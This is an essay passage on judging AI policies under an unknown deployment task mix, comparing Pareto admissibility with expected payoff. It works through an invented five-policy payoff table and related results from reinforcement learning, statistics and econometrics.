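# Judging AI policies when the mix of future tasks is unknown: Pareto admissibility and expected payoff

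## The evaluation problem and a worked payoff table

Developers usually have to approve an AI system, or choose between several, before anyone knows which tasks it will face. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, provides terms for this problem. Developers choose a policy, a rule that fixes what the system does after every possible history of observations, and they are uncertain about the scenarios in which it will have to act. An assistant that handles ordinary questions very well may fail badly when a user tries to trick it, and how much that failure should count depends on how many users will try.

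There are two competing standards for judging policies when the mix of future tasks is unknown. Pareto admissibility rules out a policy only if another available policy does at least as well in every scenario and better in at least one. The expected-payoff standard assumes a probability distribution over scenarios and ranks policies by their average payoff under it.

Admissibility comes from the statistician Abraham Wald, who founded statistical decision theory. Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, described each statistical procedure by its risk (its expected loss as a function of the unknown true state) and compared procedures state by state. Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, then included admissible strategies in a general theory. The expected-payoff standard, in the form relevant here, comes from Leonard Savage, whose 1954 book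 *The Foundations of Statistics* set out subjective expected utility, under which a person whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions chooses as if she assigned probabilities to the possible states and maximised expected utility. This division of credit is slightly too simple, because Wald also worked with assumed distributions, and Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, trace one worst-case rule to each man.

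### Tested on one mix, used on another

In an early handwriting-recognition competition at NIST, the American standards institute, Census workers wrote the training samples and high-school students wrote the official test samples. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) reports that systems with less than 1 per cent error on held-out samples of the Census workers' writing did substantially worse on the students'. The low error rate was a correct average for the Census workers but a poor predictor of performance on the students' writing. Yann LeCun later made the MNIST collection by re-dividing the data so that the training and test sets each included both groups. He could do that because he had samples from both. Before a release, a developer has at best samples from earlier use, and the release itself may change who uses the system and what they ask for.

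Earlier use can still be a good guide to future use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real conversations with an OpenAI model already in service, removed its last reply, had a candidate model write a new one, and counted the misbehaviour. They compared this with OpenAI's usual test on "challenging prompts", which earlier models had answered badly. In the 13 cases where the real frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, the replayed conversations predicted the direction of change correctly 12 times and the challenging prompts 7 times. Thirteen cases from one company is a small sample, but the result is what one would expect if it matters how closely the test mix resembles the eventual mix. Replays of WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, were also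 less accurate than replays of recent traffic, missing the real rates by an average factor of 2.44 rather than 1.75.

Somewhat surprisingly, the largest errors came from imperfect reconstruction of the model's working environment. Changes in the traffic caused much less error, so the old mix seems to be a fair substitute for the new one between neighbouring releases of one product. Williams and colleagues do not extend this conclusion to a model with new abilities, and they treat every forecast as conditional on the traffic they sampled. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), these experiments also cannot assess behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages.

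Performance can fall between evaluation and deployment even when the task mix stays the same. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) discusses language models that scored 95 per cent in evaluation and 34 per cent in deployment. It attributes the drop partly to test tasks that differed from those in real use and partly to a scoring criterion that did not track the outcome people cared about. The rest of the argument assumes that the scores are sound and considers only uncertainty about the task mix.

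### Five policies and three kinds of request

Let $\Pi$ be the set of available policies and $S$ the list of scenarios. A scenario is one fully specified situation or type of task that the policy may face. Papers also call scenarios states of nature, environments or levels. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) start from a simulator with free parameters, such as the positions of obstacles in a maze, and each complete setting of the parameters gives one scenario. The payoff $u(\pi,s)$ is the expected score of policy $\pi$ in scenario $s$, averaged over any remaining randomness.

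Suppose a developer has five candidate policies for an assistant and sorts the requests it may receive into three scenarios. The payoffs are invented and use a common scale where higher is better.

| Policy | Routine | Unusual | Hostile |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Specialist | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Generalist | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| Cautious | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Compromise | 8 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Laggard | 6 | 5 | 3 |

The Specialist is excellent at routine work but worthless against hostile users. The Cautious policy gets the same modest score in every case, like an assistant that gives only short, safe answers.

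Policy $\pi$ dominates policy $\pi'$ if $u(\pi,s)\ge u(\pi',s)$ for every scenario $s$ and $u(\pi,s)>u(\pi',s)$ for at least one. The Generalist dominates the Laggard because it scores 7 to the Laggard's 6 in one scenario and 6 to 5 in another, and the two tie at 3 in the third. A policy is admissible, or Pareto optimal across scenarios, if no available policy dominates it. Dennis and colleagues use a much more demanding relation, "total domination", which holds only when one policy's best result across all scenarios is below the other's worst. No pair in the table meets this condition. For example, the Generalist's worst score is 3, which is below the Laggard's best score of 6.

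A mixture picks one of several policies at random with fixed probabilities. If it uses $\pi$ with probability $\lambda$ and $\pi'$ otherwise, its payoff in scenario $s$ is $\lambda u(\pi,s)+(1-\lambda)u(\pi',s)$. An equal mixture of the Specialist and the Generalist therefore has payoffs of 8.5, 5 and 1.5 in the three scenarios. Which policies count as admissible depends on whether a developer may deploy mixtures.

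Regret is the gap, within one scenario, between a policy's payoff and the best payoff available there:

$$r(\pi,s)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi}u(\pi',s)-u(\pi,s).$$

On hostile requests, the Cautious policy has the highest payoff, 4, so the Specialist has a regret of 4 and the Generalist a regret of 1. On routine requests, the Specialist has no regret and the Cautious policy has a regret of 6. A policy can have both a low payoff and low regret if the scenario is hard for every policy.

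None of these definitions involves how often a scenario occurs. Two distributions bring that in. The deployment distribution $q$ gives the true frequencies with which the scenarios will occur in use, and before release nobody has it. A prior $p$ is the distribution an evaluator assumes, whether from logs, expert judgement or convention. The expected payoff of a policy under a prior is

$$U_p(\pi)=\sum_{s\in S}p(s)\,u(\pi,s),$$

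and a Bayes policy for $p$ is one with the highest value of $U_p$. With $q$ in place of $p$, the same sum gives the average the policy will really earn.

### The ranking turns over

One possible mix has 80 per cent routine, 15 per cent unusual and 5 per cent hostile requests, and another has 20, 30 and 50 per cent. Under the mostly routine mix, the Specialist averages $0.80\times10+0.15\times4+0.05\times0=8.6$. The same calculation gives the other averages.

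| Policy | Average under 80/15/5 | Average under 20/30/50 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Specialist | 8.6 | 3.2 |
| Generalist | 6.65 | 4.7 |
| Cautious | 4 | 4 |
| Compromise | 7.1 | 3.2 |
| Laggard | 5.7 | 4.2 |

The Specialist leads by a wide margin under the routine mix. Under the hostile mix, the Generalist leads and the Specialist ties for last place, behind even the Laggard. The payoffs within each scenario are the same under both mixes. Two evaluators could therefore agree on every number in the payoff table but recommend different policies because they hold different views about future users, without either making an arithmetic mistake.

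One can find exactly where the recommendation flips between these two policies. The Specialist gains 3 points over the Generalist on each routine request, loses 2 on each unusual one and loses 3 on each hostile one. It has the higher average when

$$3p_{\text{routine}}>2p_{\text{unusual}}+3p_{\text{hostile}}.$$

Any mix with more than half routine requests satisfies this condition, whatever the rest consists of, and for any such mix the Specialist also beats the other three policies. An evaluator therefore sometimes needs to know only which side of a threshold the mix falls on.

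### How much the evaluator knows

In the most favourable case, the evaluator knows the deployment distribution and only has to compute the averages. A mature product with stable use and complete logs comes close to this, but knowledge of the distribution can go out of date. The payoffs may also change over time. Thomas and colleagues tested two GPT-5.6 models on questions sorted by date and found that scores fell over the years on a task about scientific citations and rose on one about the news. Across 19 open models and 12 dated collections of tasks, the latest year's score predicted the next year's with about a third less error than the average of all earlier years.

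More often the evidence narrows the distribution without fixing it, and the evaluator is left with a set of priors, made up of all the distributions she is unwilling to rule out. Incomplete logs alone can produce such a set. Williams and colleagues, for example, excluded temporary chats, business accounts, API traffic and users who had not allowed such use of their data. Suppose the visible logs follow the 80/15/5 mix and cover nine tenths of all past requests. The share of routine requests in the hidden tenth could be anything from zero to 100 per cent, so the overall routine share lies between 72 and 82 per cent. This is a simple case of a bound that Dominitz and Manski set out for missing data, in which the width of the interval equals the unobserved fraction, so reading more of the visible logs does not narrow it.

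Here routine requests exceed half under every distribution in the set, and the Specialist has the higher expected payoff under all of them, so the uncertainty does not affect the choice of policy. If the logs cover only half of the traffic, however, the routine share could be anywhere from 40 to 90 per cent. If the unlogged half is entirely hostile, the true mix is 40/7.5/52.5, and the Specialist averages 4.3 while the Generalist averages about 4.8. The better policy is therefore no longer the same under every distribution in the set.

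The evaluator could get a single answer again by assuming that the hidden traffic resembles the visible traffic. The mix would then be 80/15/5, and the evaluator would again choose the Specialist. The assumption might be true, but business customers and programmers plausibly use an assistant differently from people chatting to it, and the evaluator cannot tell from the logs whether they do. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, calls this habit of using an unsupported assumption to get a precise answer "incredible certitude", and observes that many scientists prefer it to reporting a range.

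For a new kind of product there may be no relevant logs, so the evaluator has only the list of scenarios. Any distribution over routine, unusual and hostile requests is then possible, including one in which all requests are hostile and the Cautious policy does best. Dominitz and Manski follow the economist Daniel Ellsberg in calling this condition ambiguity; it is also called deep uncertainty or Knightian uncertainty. Dominance still applies because it uses no probabilities, as do rules that use only the worst payoff or the worst regret, but calculating an expected payoff requires a prior.

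All of this assumes that the list is complete, which it may not be. Dominitz and Manski, borrowing a familiar phrase, say that decision theory covers "known unknowns" and has to leave "unknown unknowns" aside. Dennis and colleagues doubt that developers can always list every relevant edge case, even for a robot that picks objects out of a bin.

A subtler fault is to describe the scenarios too narrowly, as a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 illustrates. The outage affected up to 130,000 customers, and driverless taxis stopped in the streets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation before they proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company had introduced these checks early in its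 deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages. This time the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions in a day, the requests piled up, and the delays added to the congestion. A payoff table needs a separate column for a city-wide outage, because a column for "one dark traffic light" would have misled an evaluator when the payoff at each light depended on how many others were also dark.

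Leaving cases off the list also damages the admissibility test, although the test uses no probabilities. If the evaluator deletes the hostile column from the table of five policies, the Specialist scores 10 and 4 against the Cautious policy's 4 and 4. The Specialist then dominates the Cautious policy, so the evaluator rejects the policy that does best against hostile users. Including impossible cases has the opposite effect. If hostile requests could never reach this assistant, their column would keep the Cautious policy admissible when it should be eliminated. Dominitz and Manski describe both errors in general terms and know of no formula for a realistic list, which has to come from knowledge of the system and its future users.

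## Pareto admissibility and when it rules out nothing

The dominance test is simplest to apply by comparing the five policies two at a time. The Generalist dominates the Laggard, and no other policy dominates another. The Specialist scores highest on routine requests, the Generalist on unusual ones and the Cautious policy on hostile ones, so no policy in the table dominates any of these three. The Compromise leads in no scenario, but no policy dominates it either, because the Specialist scores lower on unusual and hostile requests and the other three score lower on routine ones.

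### Dominance by a mixture

The Compromise fails the test if the developer may also use mixtures. An even mixture of the Specialist and the Generalist beats it in all three scenarios.

| Policy | Routine | Unusual | Hostile |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Compromise | 8 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Half Specialist, half Generalist | 8.5 | 5 | 1.5 |

The even split is not essential. If the mixture runs the Specialist with probability $\lambda$, its payoffs are $7+3\lambda$, $6-2\lambda$ and $3-3\lambda$, and it dominates the Compromise for every $\lambda$ from 1/3 to 3/4. In general, a mixture dominates a policy $\pi$ if there are probabilities $\lambda_i$, adding up to one, such that

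$$\sum_i \lambda_i\,u(\pi_i,s)\ \ge\ u(\pi,s)\quad\text{for every scenario } s,$$

with strict inequality for at least one $s$. Linear programming either finds such probabilities or shows that there are none, so the test is practical even for long lists of policies.

A developer who randomises between two admissible policies can end up with an inadmissible one. For example, an even mixture of the Specialist and the Cautious policy has payoffs of 7, 4 and 2, and the Generalist, with 7, 6 and 3, dominates it.

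Statistical decision theory usually allows mixtures. *Bayes with No Shame* (Polson and Zantedeschi, 2026), for example, defines admissibility against all randomised rules. This makes the set of attainable results convex, meaning that it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its members. For a developer, the value of a mixture depends on when the random draw is made. If the software makes a new draw for each request, its average over many hostile requests will be close to 1.5. If the developer draws once and ships the policy drawn, there is an even chance that she ships the Specialist, which scores 0 on hostile requests when the Compromise would have scored 0.5. The mixture is then better only for someone willing to judge that gamble by its average.

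Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, point out that officials may also object to giving a treatment to a random part of a population because it is inconvenient or seems unfair to those who miss out. Users of an assistant could likewise object to a lottery over the quality of their answers. If the developer excludes mixtures, four of the five policies are admissible. If she allows them, only the Specialist, the Generalist, the Cautious policy and some of their mixtures are admissible.

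### What the test can and cannot settle

The main advantage of admissibility is that it needs no prior. Two evaluators may expect very different users and still agree that the Generalist averages at least as much as the Laggard, because it is never worse in any scenario. The pairwise test also needs no common scale across scenarios. An evaluator could double every score in the hostile column, or replace the scores in each column with ranks, and the Generalist would still dominate the Laggard. Ranks are not enough for comparisons with mixtures, because an average of ranks is meaningless. The test also imposes no outside standard since, as Polson and Zantedeschi point out, a rule that fails it fails by the analyst's own loss function.

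But the test cannot rank the policies that pass. It gives no reason to prefer the Generalist to the Specialist or the Cautious policy, although these are the choices a developer would hesitate over.

A policy that passes the admissibility test can still be worse than one that fails. The Cautious policy is admissible and the Laggard is not, yet the Laggard scores higher on routine requests (6 against 4) and on unusual ones (5 against 4). It also has the higher average under both of the mixes considered earlier. The Laggard fails only because the Generalist is available and is better. A developer who discards the Laggard and then picks the Cautious policy may well end up worse off.

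### Natural rules that fail

This test is weak, but it rules out more than obvious blunders. In 1955 the statistician Charles Stein found that it rejects one of the most natural rules in statistics.

Suppose someone wants to estimate $n$ unknown quantities $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_n$ and has one measurement $X_i$ of each, with independent, normally distributed errors of variance 1. The obvious rule is to report each measurement as it stands. Every possible list of true values is a scenario, and the score is the expected total squared error, where lower is better. The obvious rule has a total error of exactly $n$ in every scenario. The James–Stein estimator instead shrinks all the measurements towards zero by a common factor:

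$$\hat\theta=\left(1-\frac{n-2}{\lVert X\rVert^2}\right)X,\qquad \text{total error}=n-(n-2)^2\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{1}{\lVert X\rVert^2}\right],$$

where $\lVert X\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared measurements. For three or more quantities, the term after the minus sign is positive whatever the true values are, so the James–Stein estimator dominates the obvious rule. With ten quantities that all happen to be zero, the total error drops from 10 to 2. The gain shrinks as the true values move away from zero but never disappears.

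The quantities need not be related. They could be a country's wheat yield, the attendance at a tennis tournament and the weight of a chocolate bar. The James–Stein estimator still dominates because the score is the total error, so it can make the wheat estimate worse if it improves the others by more. Someone who cares only about wheat has no reason to use it, and if each error had its own column in the payoff table, it would no longer dominate.

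A simpler case is forecasting the next toss of a possibly biased coin after $S$ heads in $n$ tosses. Polson and Zantedeschi score such forecasts by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Under this score, forecasting heads with probability $(S+\tfrac12)/(n+1)$ dominates the more natural forecast of $S/n$. After three heads in three tosses, $S/n$ gives tails a probability of zero, so the loss is infinite if tails comes up next. Any coin that can land on both sides has some chance of producing this sequence, so the expected loss of $S/n$ is infinite for every such coin. The forecast $(S+\tfrac12)/(n+1)$ gives heads a probability of 0.875 after three heads, and its expected loss is always finite.

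Both problems have infinitely many scenarios, so a large number of scenarios does not by itself make the test useless. But the scenarios in each problem have a lot in common. Stein's measurements always scatter around the true values, and the coin's past tosses always have the same bias as its next one. The data are never systematically misleading, so no scenario rewards a rule for misreading them.

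### All computable environments

Without such common structure, admissibility can fail to rule out any policy. The clearest example comes from general reinforcement learning, which studies agents that learn by trial and error in an environment they know almost nothing about. At each step the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Its payoff is the expected weighted sum of its rewards, with weights $\gamma_1,\gamma_2,\dots$ that make later rewards count for less, divided by the sum of the weights so that the payoff also lies between 0 and 1.

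Marcus Hutter proposed an ideal agent for this problem, AIXI, which maximises its expected payoff under a prior over all computable environments. In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002), he proved that agents of this type are Pareto optimal and described Pareto optimality as a necessary condition for an agent that aims to be optimal. Leike and Hutter later showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that every other policy is also Pareto optimal, so the property gives no reason to prefer AIXI.

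The proof is by contradiction. Suppose some policy $\pi$ is not Pareto optimal. Then another policy $\tilde\pi$ does at least as well in every computable environment and strictly better in at least one. The two policies must choose different actions at some point, since otherwise they would earn the same everywhere. Consider the first history after which they choose different actions, and call the next step $k$. Before step $k$, both have taken the same actions and received the same observations and rewards.

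Now construct an environment especially for this pair. For the first $k-1$ steps it simply replays the observations and rewards from that history. Both policies therefore reach step $k$ with the same record and the same earnings. If the agent then takes the action that $\pi$ would take, the environment pays 1 at every step forever. After any other action it pays 0 forever. Policy $\pi$ gets the stream of ones and $\tilde\pi$ gets the zeros, so $\pi$ finishes ahead by

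$$\frac{\gamma_k+\gamma_{k+1}+\cdots}{\gamma_1+\gamma_2+\cdots}.$$

This is greater than zero, because if rewards from step $k$ on had no weight, two policies that agree until then would have the same value in every environment. So the rival is strictly worse than $\pi$ in at least one environment and does not dominate it.

For example, if each step has 0.9 times the weight of the one before and the policies first differ at step 10, the lead is $0.9^9$, or about 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1. Leike and Hutter call these constructions "buddy environments". Each is computable even if $\pi$ is not, because its program stores only one finite history and one action. A policy may need a different buddy environment against each rival, but the class of all computable environments contains them all.

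An agent that always does nothing is therefore Pareto optimal, just as AIXI is. We cannot use Pareto optimality to distinguish between the two, even if one is better than the other.

Pareto admissibility still rules out nothing when policies choose their actions at random. Leike (2016) extended the proof to these policies in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*. If two such policies differ, then after some history one is more likely than the other to take a certain action, and the buddy environment rewards that action.

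Leike and Hutter remark that the proof needs only a finite-state environment, in which a finite number of hidden internal states determines what happens next. This environment can be built with one state for each step up to the disagreement, plus one that always gives a reward of 1 and one that always gives a reward of 0. A developer who admits only finite-state environments therefore still cannot use Pareto admissibility to reject any policy.

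The same approach works on the table of five policies. Suppose some customers use old software that accepts only an outdated file format, and only the Laggard still produces files in that format.

| Policy | Routine | Unusual | Hostile | Old format |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Specialist | 10 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Generalist | 7 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Cautious | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Compromise | 8 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
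| Laggard | 6 | 5 | 3 | 10 |

The Laggard is now admissible, even against mixtures, because any mixture that sometimes runs another policy averages less than 10 in the last column. It would still be admissible if its score there were 0.01 or if only one such customer existed. The ranking by expected payoff is much harder to change. If the other requests keep their 80/15/5 proportions, the Laggard overtakes the Generalist only when old-format requests exceed about 9 per cent of the total, and the Specialist only when they exceed about 22 per cent.

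A table with three or four scenarios covers far less than all computable environments, and most such tables will contain no scenario made to suit a bad policy. The risk of including one grows with the range of tasks that a system is supposed to handle. A general-purpose assistant will eventually meet users with almost any preference, including some who like whatever a bad policy does.

### Treatments whose effect the data cannot settle

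Something similar happens in economics without environments designed to reward a particular rule. In a manuscript for the *Review of Economic Studies*, Montiel Olea and colleagues consider an official who must decide what share of a population should receive a new treatment. She has estimates with normally distributed errors of known variance, but they come from other places or groups of people. Even with unlimited data of this kind, she might not learn whether the treatment would help her own population. Econometricians call an effect partially identified when perfect knowledge of the data's distribution would narrow it to a range but not a single value.

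The same economists give a simple case in *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2026). A trial elsewhere yields an estimate $Y$ of the treatment's effect there, $\mu$. The effect at home, $\mu^*$, may differ from $\mu$ by up to a known amount $k$. If $k$ is 3 and the effect elsewhere is 1, the effect at home could be anywhere from −2 to 4. The official's policy is a decision rule that sets the share of people to treat for every possible estimate. Each possible pair of effects $(\mu,\mu^*)$ is a scenario.

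The theorem of Montiel Olea and colleagues requires that the effect at home could be either positive or negative throughout a region of possible values of the parameters that govern the data. The simple case meets this condition because $\mu^*$ could have either sign whenever $\mu$ is between $-k$ and $k$. Every decision rule is then admissible, including one that ignores the estimate and tosses a coin, and one that treats everybody only when the trial went very badly.

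To see why, suppose one rule dominates another, and consider any $\mu$ between $-k$ and $k$. The treatment could be harmful or beneficial at home, and both scenarios produce the same distribution of estimates, so each rule treats the same average share of people in both. If the dominating rule treats a larger share than the other rule, it does worse in the harmful scenario, and if it treats a smaller share, it does worse in the beneficial one. The two rules must therefore treat the same average share at every $\mu$ in the interval. For normally distributed data, a property called completeness means this is possible only if the rules agree at almost every estimate. The rules are then effectively the same, and neither dominates.

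If the trial instead measures the effect at home directly, so that $k=0$, a theorem published by Samuel Karlin and Herman Rubin in 1956 shows that every admissible rule has the form "treat everyone if the estimate exceeds some cutoff, otherwise no one". This eliminates the coin toss and the rule that treats after bad results. But for any positive $k$, however small, the test eliminates no rules at all.

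Part of the explanation is that normally distributed errors can be arbitrarily large. Even a very high estimate leaves a tiny chance that the treatment is harmful, so a strange response to it could still be right. Montiel Olea and colleagues give a counterexample with bounded errors. Suppose the estimate is never off by more than 1 and $k$ is also 1. An estimate above 2 then proves that the treatment helps, and one below −2 proves that it harms. A rule that treats everyone in the first case, no one in the second, and half the population in all other cases dominates the coin toss. The theorem also covers many other distributions, but this example shows that it does not cover all of them.

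### Leaving out implausible scenarios

The natural response to these results is to exclude far-fetched scenarios, which requires a criterion for choosing them. Simplicity does not help much, since buddy environments can have finitely many states. Forbidding permanent consequences would not be enough either. An environment could give rewards of 1 or 0 for a very long time and then treat all agents alike, and the favoured policy would still do better because distant rewards count for little. In the treatment problem, the test still rejects nothing as long as $k$ is above zero, even if the official insists that conditions at home and abroad are almost identical. To get her cutoff rules back, she would have to assume no difference at all, which is the kind of unsupported precision that Manski warns against.

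Restrictions based on real knowledge can work better. For instance, if the assistant cannot produce files, the developer can delete the old-format column, and the Generalist dominates the Laggard again. She doesn't need to assign any numerical probabilities. She only has to claim that the old-format scenario has no chance of occurring, which she can defend by pointing to how the product works.

Deleting a scenario because it is merely unlikely is different, because the developer must judge its probability, at least roughly, and decide how low is low enough. The result also depends on how finely she has divided the scenarios. Suppose she deletes any scenario that she expects in fewer than one request in 1,000. If 5 per cent of requests are hostile and she lists them as 100 equally common types of attack, each type accounts for one request in 2,000, so she deletes them all. The Specialist then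 dominates the Cautious policy, although 5 per cent of requests are still hostile. If she had listed all hostile requests as a single scenario, she would have kept both policies.

I think this makes a probability cutoff the worst of both worlds.

The developer has to estimate probabilities, which admissibility was supposed to make unnecessary, and then uses them only to decide whether to keep or delete each scenario's column. A scenario with a probability just above the cutoff can keep a policy from being eliminated, but it would be ignored if its probability were slightly lower.

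### Ignoring small differences

Another response is to count only differences larger than some tolerance $\delta$. A rival then eliminates a policy if the rival is never behind by more than $\delta$ and is ahead by more than $\delta$ in at least one scenario.

This matters in the treatment problem. Suppose the estimate has a standard deviation of 1 and $k$ is 0.001. A strange rule treats everyone if the estimate is between 0 and 10 but no one if it is higher, while a sensible rule treats everyone whenever the estimate is positive. The sensible rule does not strictly dominate the strange one, because an estimate above 10 could in principle come from a harmful treatment. But compared with the strange rule, its expected loss is below $10^{-24}$ in every scenario, and it gains about 5 when the true effect is about 10, so any reasonable tolerance eliminates the strange rule.

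Among all computable environments, however, every policy that does not randomise survives even with a tolerance. Leike and Hutter use the fact that if two policies agree for the first $k-1$ steps, their payoffs in any environment differ by at most the share of the total weight that falls on step $k$ and later. The buddy environment produces a difference of exactly this size. If that share is larger than $\delta$, the rival falls too far behind in the buddy environment to eliminate the policy. Otherwise, the rival is never ahead by more than $\delta$ in any environment, so it cannot eliminate the policy either.

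A tolerance can also have odd effects on an ordinary table. With $\delta=1.5$ and the original three scenarios, the Generalist eliminates the Cautious policy because it scores only 1 point lower on hostile requests and 3 points higher on routine ones. But it no longer eliminates the Laggard, because its 1-point leads are too small to count.

The tolerance itself assigns no probabilities, but it requires a point on hostile requests to be comparable with a point on routine ones, which the simple pairwise test did not. Whether a 1-point loss on hostile requests is small enough to ignore also depends on how common they are. Such a loss lowers the average by 0.05 points if they make up 5 per cent of all requests and by 0.5 points if they make up half.

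Montiel Olea and colleagues make the test stricter without assigning probabilities to scenarios. They group together all scenarios that produce the same distribution of data, find each rule's largest expected regret within each group, and compare rules group by group on this "profiled regret". In their main example, this is enough to reject the coin toss. The official avoids judging which scenario in a group is more likely, but only by choosing to evaluate each rule on its worst scenario in that group.

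Hutter took the other route and introduced weights. He noted that a large improvement in many environments may be worth a small loss in a few, and proposed a stricter condition, balanced Pareto optimality, to allow for such trades. Each environment $\nu$ gets a positive weight $w_\nu$, and a policy $\pi$ meets the condition if, for every rival $\tilde\pi$,

$$\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\bigl(V_\nu^{\pi}-V_\nu^{\tilde\pi}\bigr)\ \ge\ 0,$$

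where $V_\nu^{\pi}$ is the payoff of $\pi$ in environment $\nu$. The weights work exactly like a prior, and Leike shows that the policies that meet the condition are the ones with the highest weighted average payoff. In the table of five policies, the Specialist therefore meets it with weights of 80, 15 and 5 per cent, and the Generalist with weights of 20, 30 and 50 per cent.

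## Expected payoff and the choice of task distribution

Once an evaluator has a prior, each policy has a single average payoff, so she can rank any two policies, which she could not do using admissibility alone. Under the mix of 80 per cent routine, 15 per cent unusual and 5 per cent hostile requests, the full ranking is Specialist, Compromise, Generalist, Laggard, Cautious.

The prior determines how large a gain in one scenario must be to offset a loss in another. Routine requests are 16 times as common as hostile ones under this mix, so giving up 1 point on routine requests raises expected payoff only if it gains more than 16 points on hostile ones. Hutter derived the general form of this trade-off from balanced Pareto optimality. If another policy does worse than the Bayes policy in scenario $s$ and better only in scenario $t$, its gain is at most its loss multiplied by $p(s)/p(t)$. With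 several scenarios, the weighted gains cannot exceed the weighted losses. Switching from the Specialist to the Generalist loses $0.80\times3=2.4$ on routine requests and gains only $0.15\times2+0.05\times3=0.45$ on the others.

Averages also show the value of knowing each request's type. A developer who knew the type of every request and ran the best policy for it would average $0.80\times10+0.15\times6+0.05\times4=9.1$. The Specialist already averages 8.6, so this knowledge would add only half a point.

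Given a prior, a developer can rank policies by something other than their average payoff. Manski and Tetenov (2023), in *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance*, see no compelling reason to consider only the mean, as Wald did, and suggest considering quantiles too. Suppose every request earns exactly the payoff in its column. Under the 80/15/5 mix, the payoff that nine requests in ten meet or exceed is 6 for the Generalist and 4 for the Specialist. A developer who ranks policies by this quantile would choose the Generalist, even if she accepts the same prior as a developer who ranks them by the mean. Savage's conditions favour the mean, but both rules need a source for the prior.

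### Observed frequencies and expert judgement

The most obvious way to estimate the future mix is to count past requests. If these are independent draws from that mix, the typical error in an observed share $p$ after $n$ requests is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With 1,000 requests and a routine share of 80 per cent, that is about 1.3 percentage points. The Specialist has a higher expected payoff than the Generalist for any routine share above half, so 1,000 requests are more than enough to choose between them. But past requests may not come from the future mix, and counting more of them does not reduce that risk.

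The assumption is easier to defend for products that face the same kind of problem repeatedly. *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues, 2021) describes a news site that has only a few chances to recommend an article before a new visitor leaves. The site can't learn much about one visitor in that time, but it can experiment on earlier visitors, estimate how their tastes vary, and use that estimate as a prior for the next one. This works if later visitors come from the same population.

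A new product has no such record, so the developer may have to ask experts. Suppose one expects the 80/15/5 mix and another expects 20/30/50. If the developer trusts them equally, her prior is the average, 50/22.5/27.5, and the Specialist has an expected payoff of 5.9 against the Generalist's 5.675. If she gives the first expert less than about 43 per cent of the weight, the Generalist does better. Her decision therefore depends on how much she trusts each expert, and she may have no record of their past forecasts.

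Experts may also be unable to state the prior behind their advice. Wolpert (2020) observes in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that designers of search algorithms usually specify a distribution of problems only implicitly, by concentrating on a particular class. Years of work on the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities, have presumably produced algorithms suited to the cases that interest researchers. Such experience can be valuable even if nobody can state the percentage of each kind of problem it assumes, but without those percentages a developer can't check whether they match her own users' tasks.

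Whatever its source, the prior gives an expected payoff under the evaluator's model. Ortega and Braun (2013), in *Generalized Thompson sampling for sequential decision-making and causal inference*, stress that this payoff generally differs from the true expected payoff. They call a policy optimised in advance for an assumed model "a very risky bet", because the designer commits to the policy before she has any evidence that the model is adequate.

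### Equal weights

An evaluator with neither data nor experts may weight all scenarios equally. The Generalist then averages 5.33 over the three scenarios and the Specialist 4.67. Suppose a colleague now splits routine requests into writing and arithmetic, and every policy scores the same on each as it did on routine requests as a whole. Over the resulting four scenarios, the Specialist averages 6 and the Generalist 5.75.

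| List of scenarios | Specialist | Generalist | Cautious |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Routine, unusual, hostile | 4.67 | 5.33 | 4 |
| Routine listed twice | 6 | 5.75 | 4 |
| Hostile listed six times | 1.75 | 3.88 | 4 |

If the colleague is a security specialist who distinguishes six types of attack, the Cautious policy ranks first. The assistant and its users are the same in all three rows. Equal weights on the longer lists are equivalent to weights of 50/25/25 and 12.5/12.5/75 on the original three scenarios, so whoever draws up the list also chooses the prior. The dominance test avoids this problem because repeating a column cannot change which policies dominate which.

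Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) write in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* that philosophers and statisticians have long abandoned the idea that a uniform distribution is an objective way to express indifference. Equal weights can still be reasonable if there is reason to think the listed cases are about equally common. Designers need such a reason when they weight a list equally, whether for a benchmark average or for domain randomisation, which trains on scenarios drawn from one fixed distribution.

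### The no-free-lunch theorem

One way to try to avoid arbitrary divisions is to list every logically possible problem separately and weight them all equally. In the 1990s, David Wolpert worked out the consequences of this weighting for supervised learning, where an algorithm sees some labelled examples and has to label the rest.

Suppose there are finitely many possible inputs, each with one of two labels, and an algorithm receives the correct labels for some of them but not all. Its error is the share of wrong labels among the inputs outside the training data. If every possible labelling $f$ has the same probability, then for every algorithm $A$

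$$\mathbb{E}_{f}\bigl[\text{error of }A\text{ outside the training data}\bigr]=\tfrac12.$$

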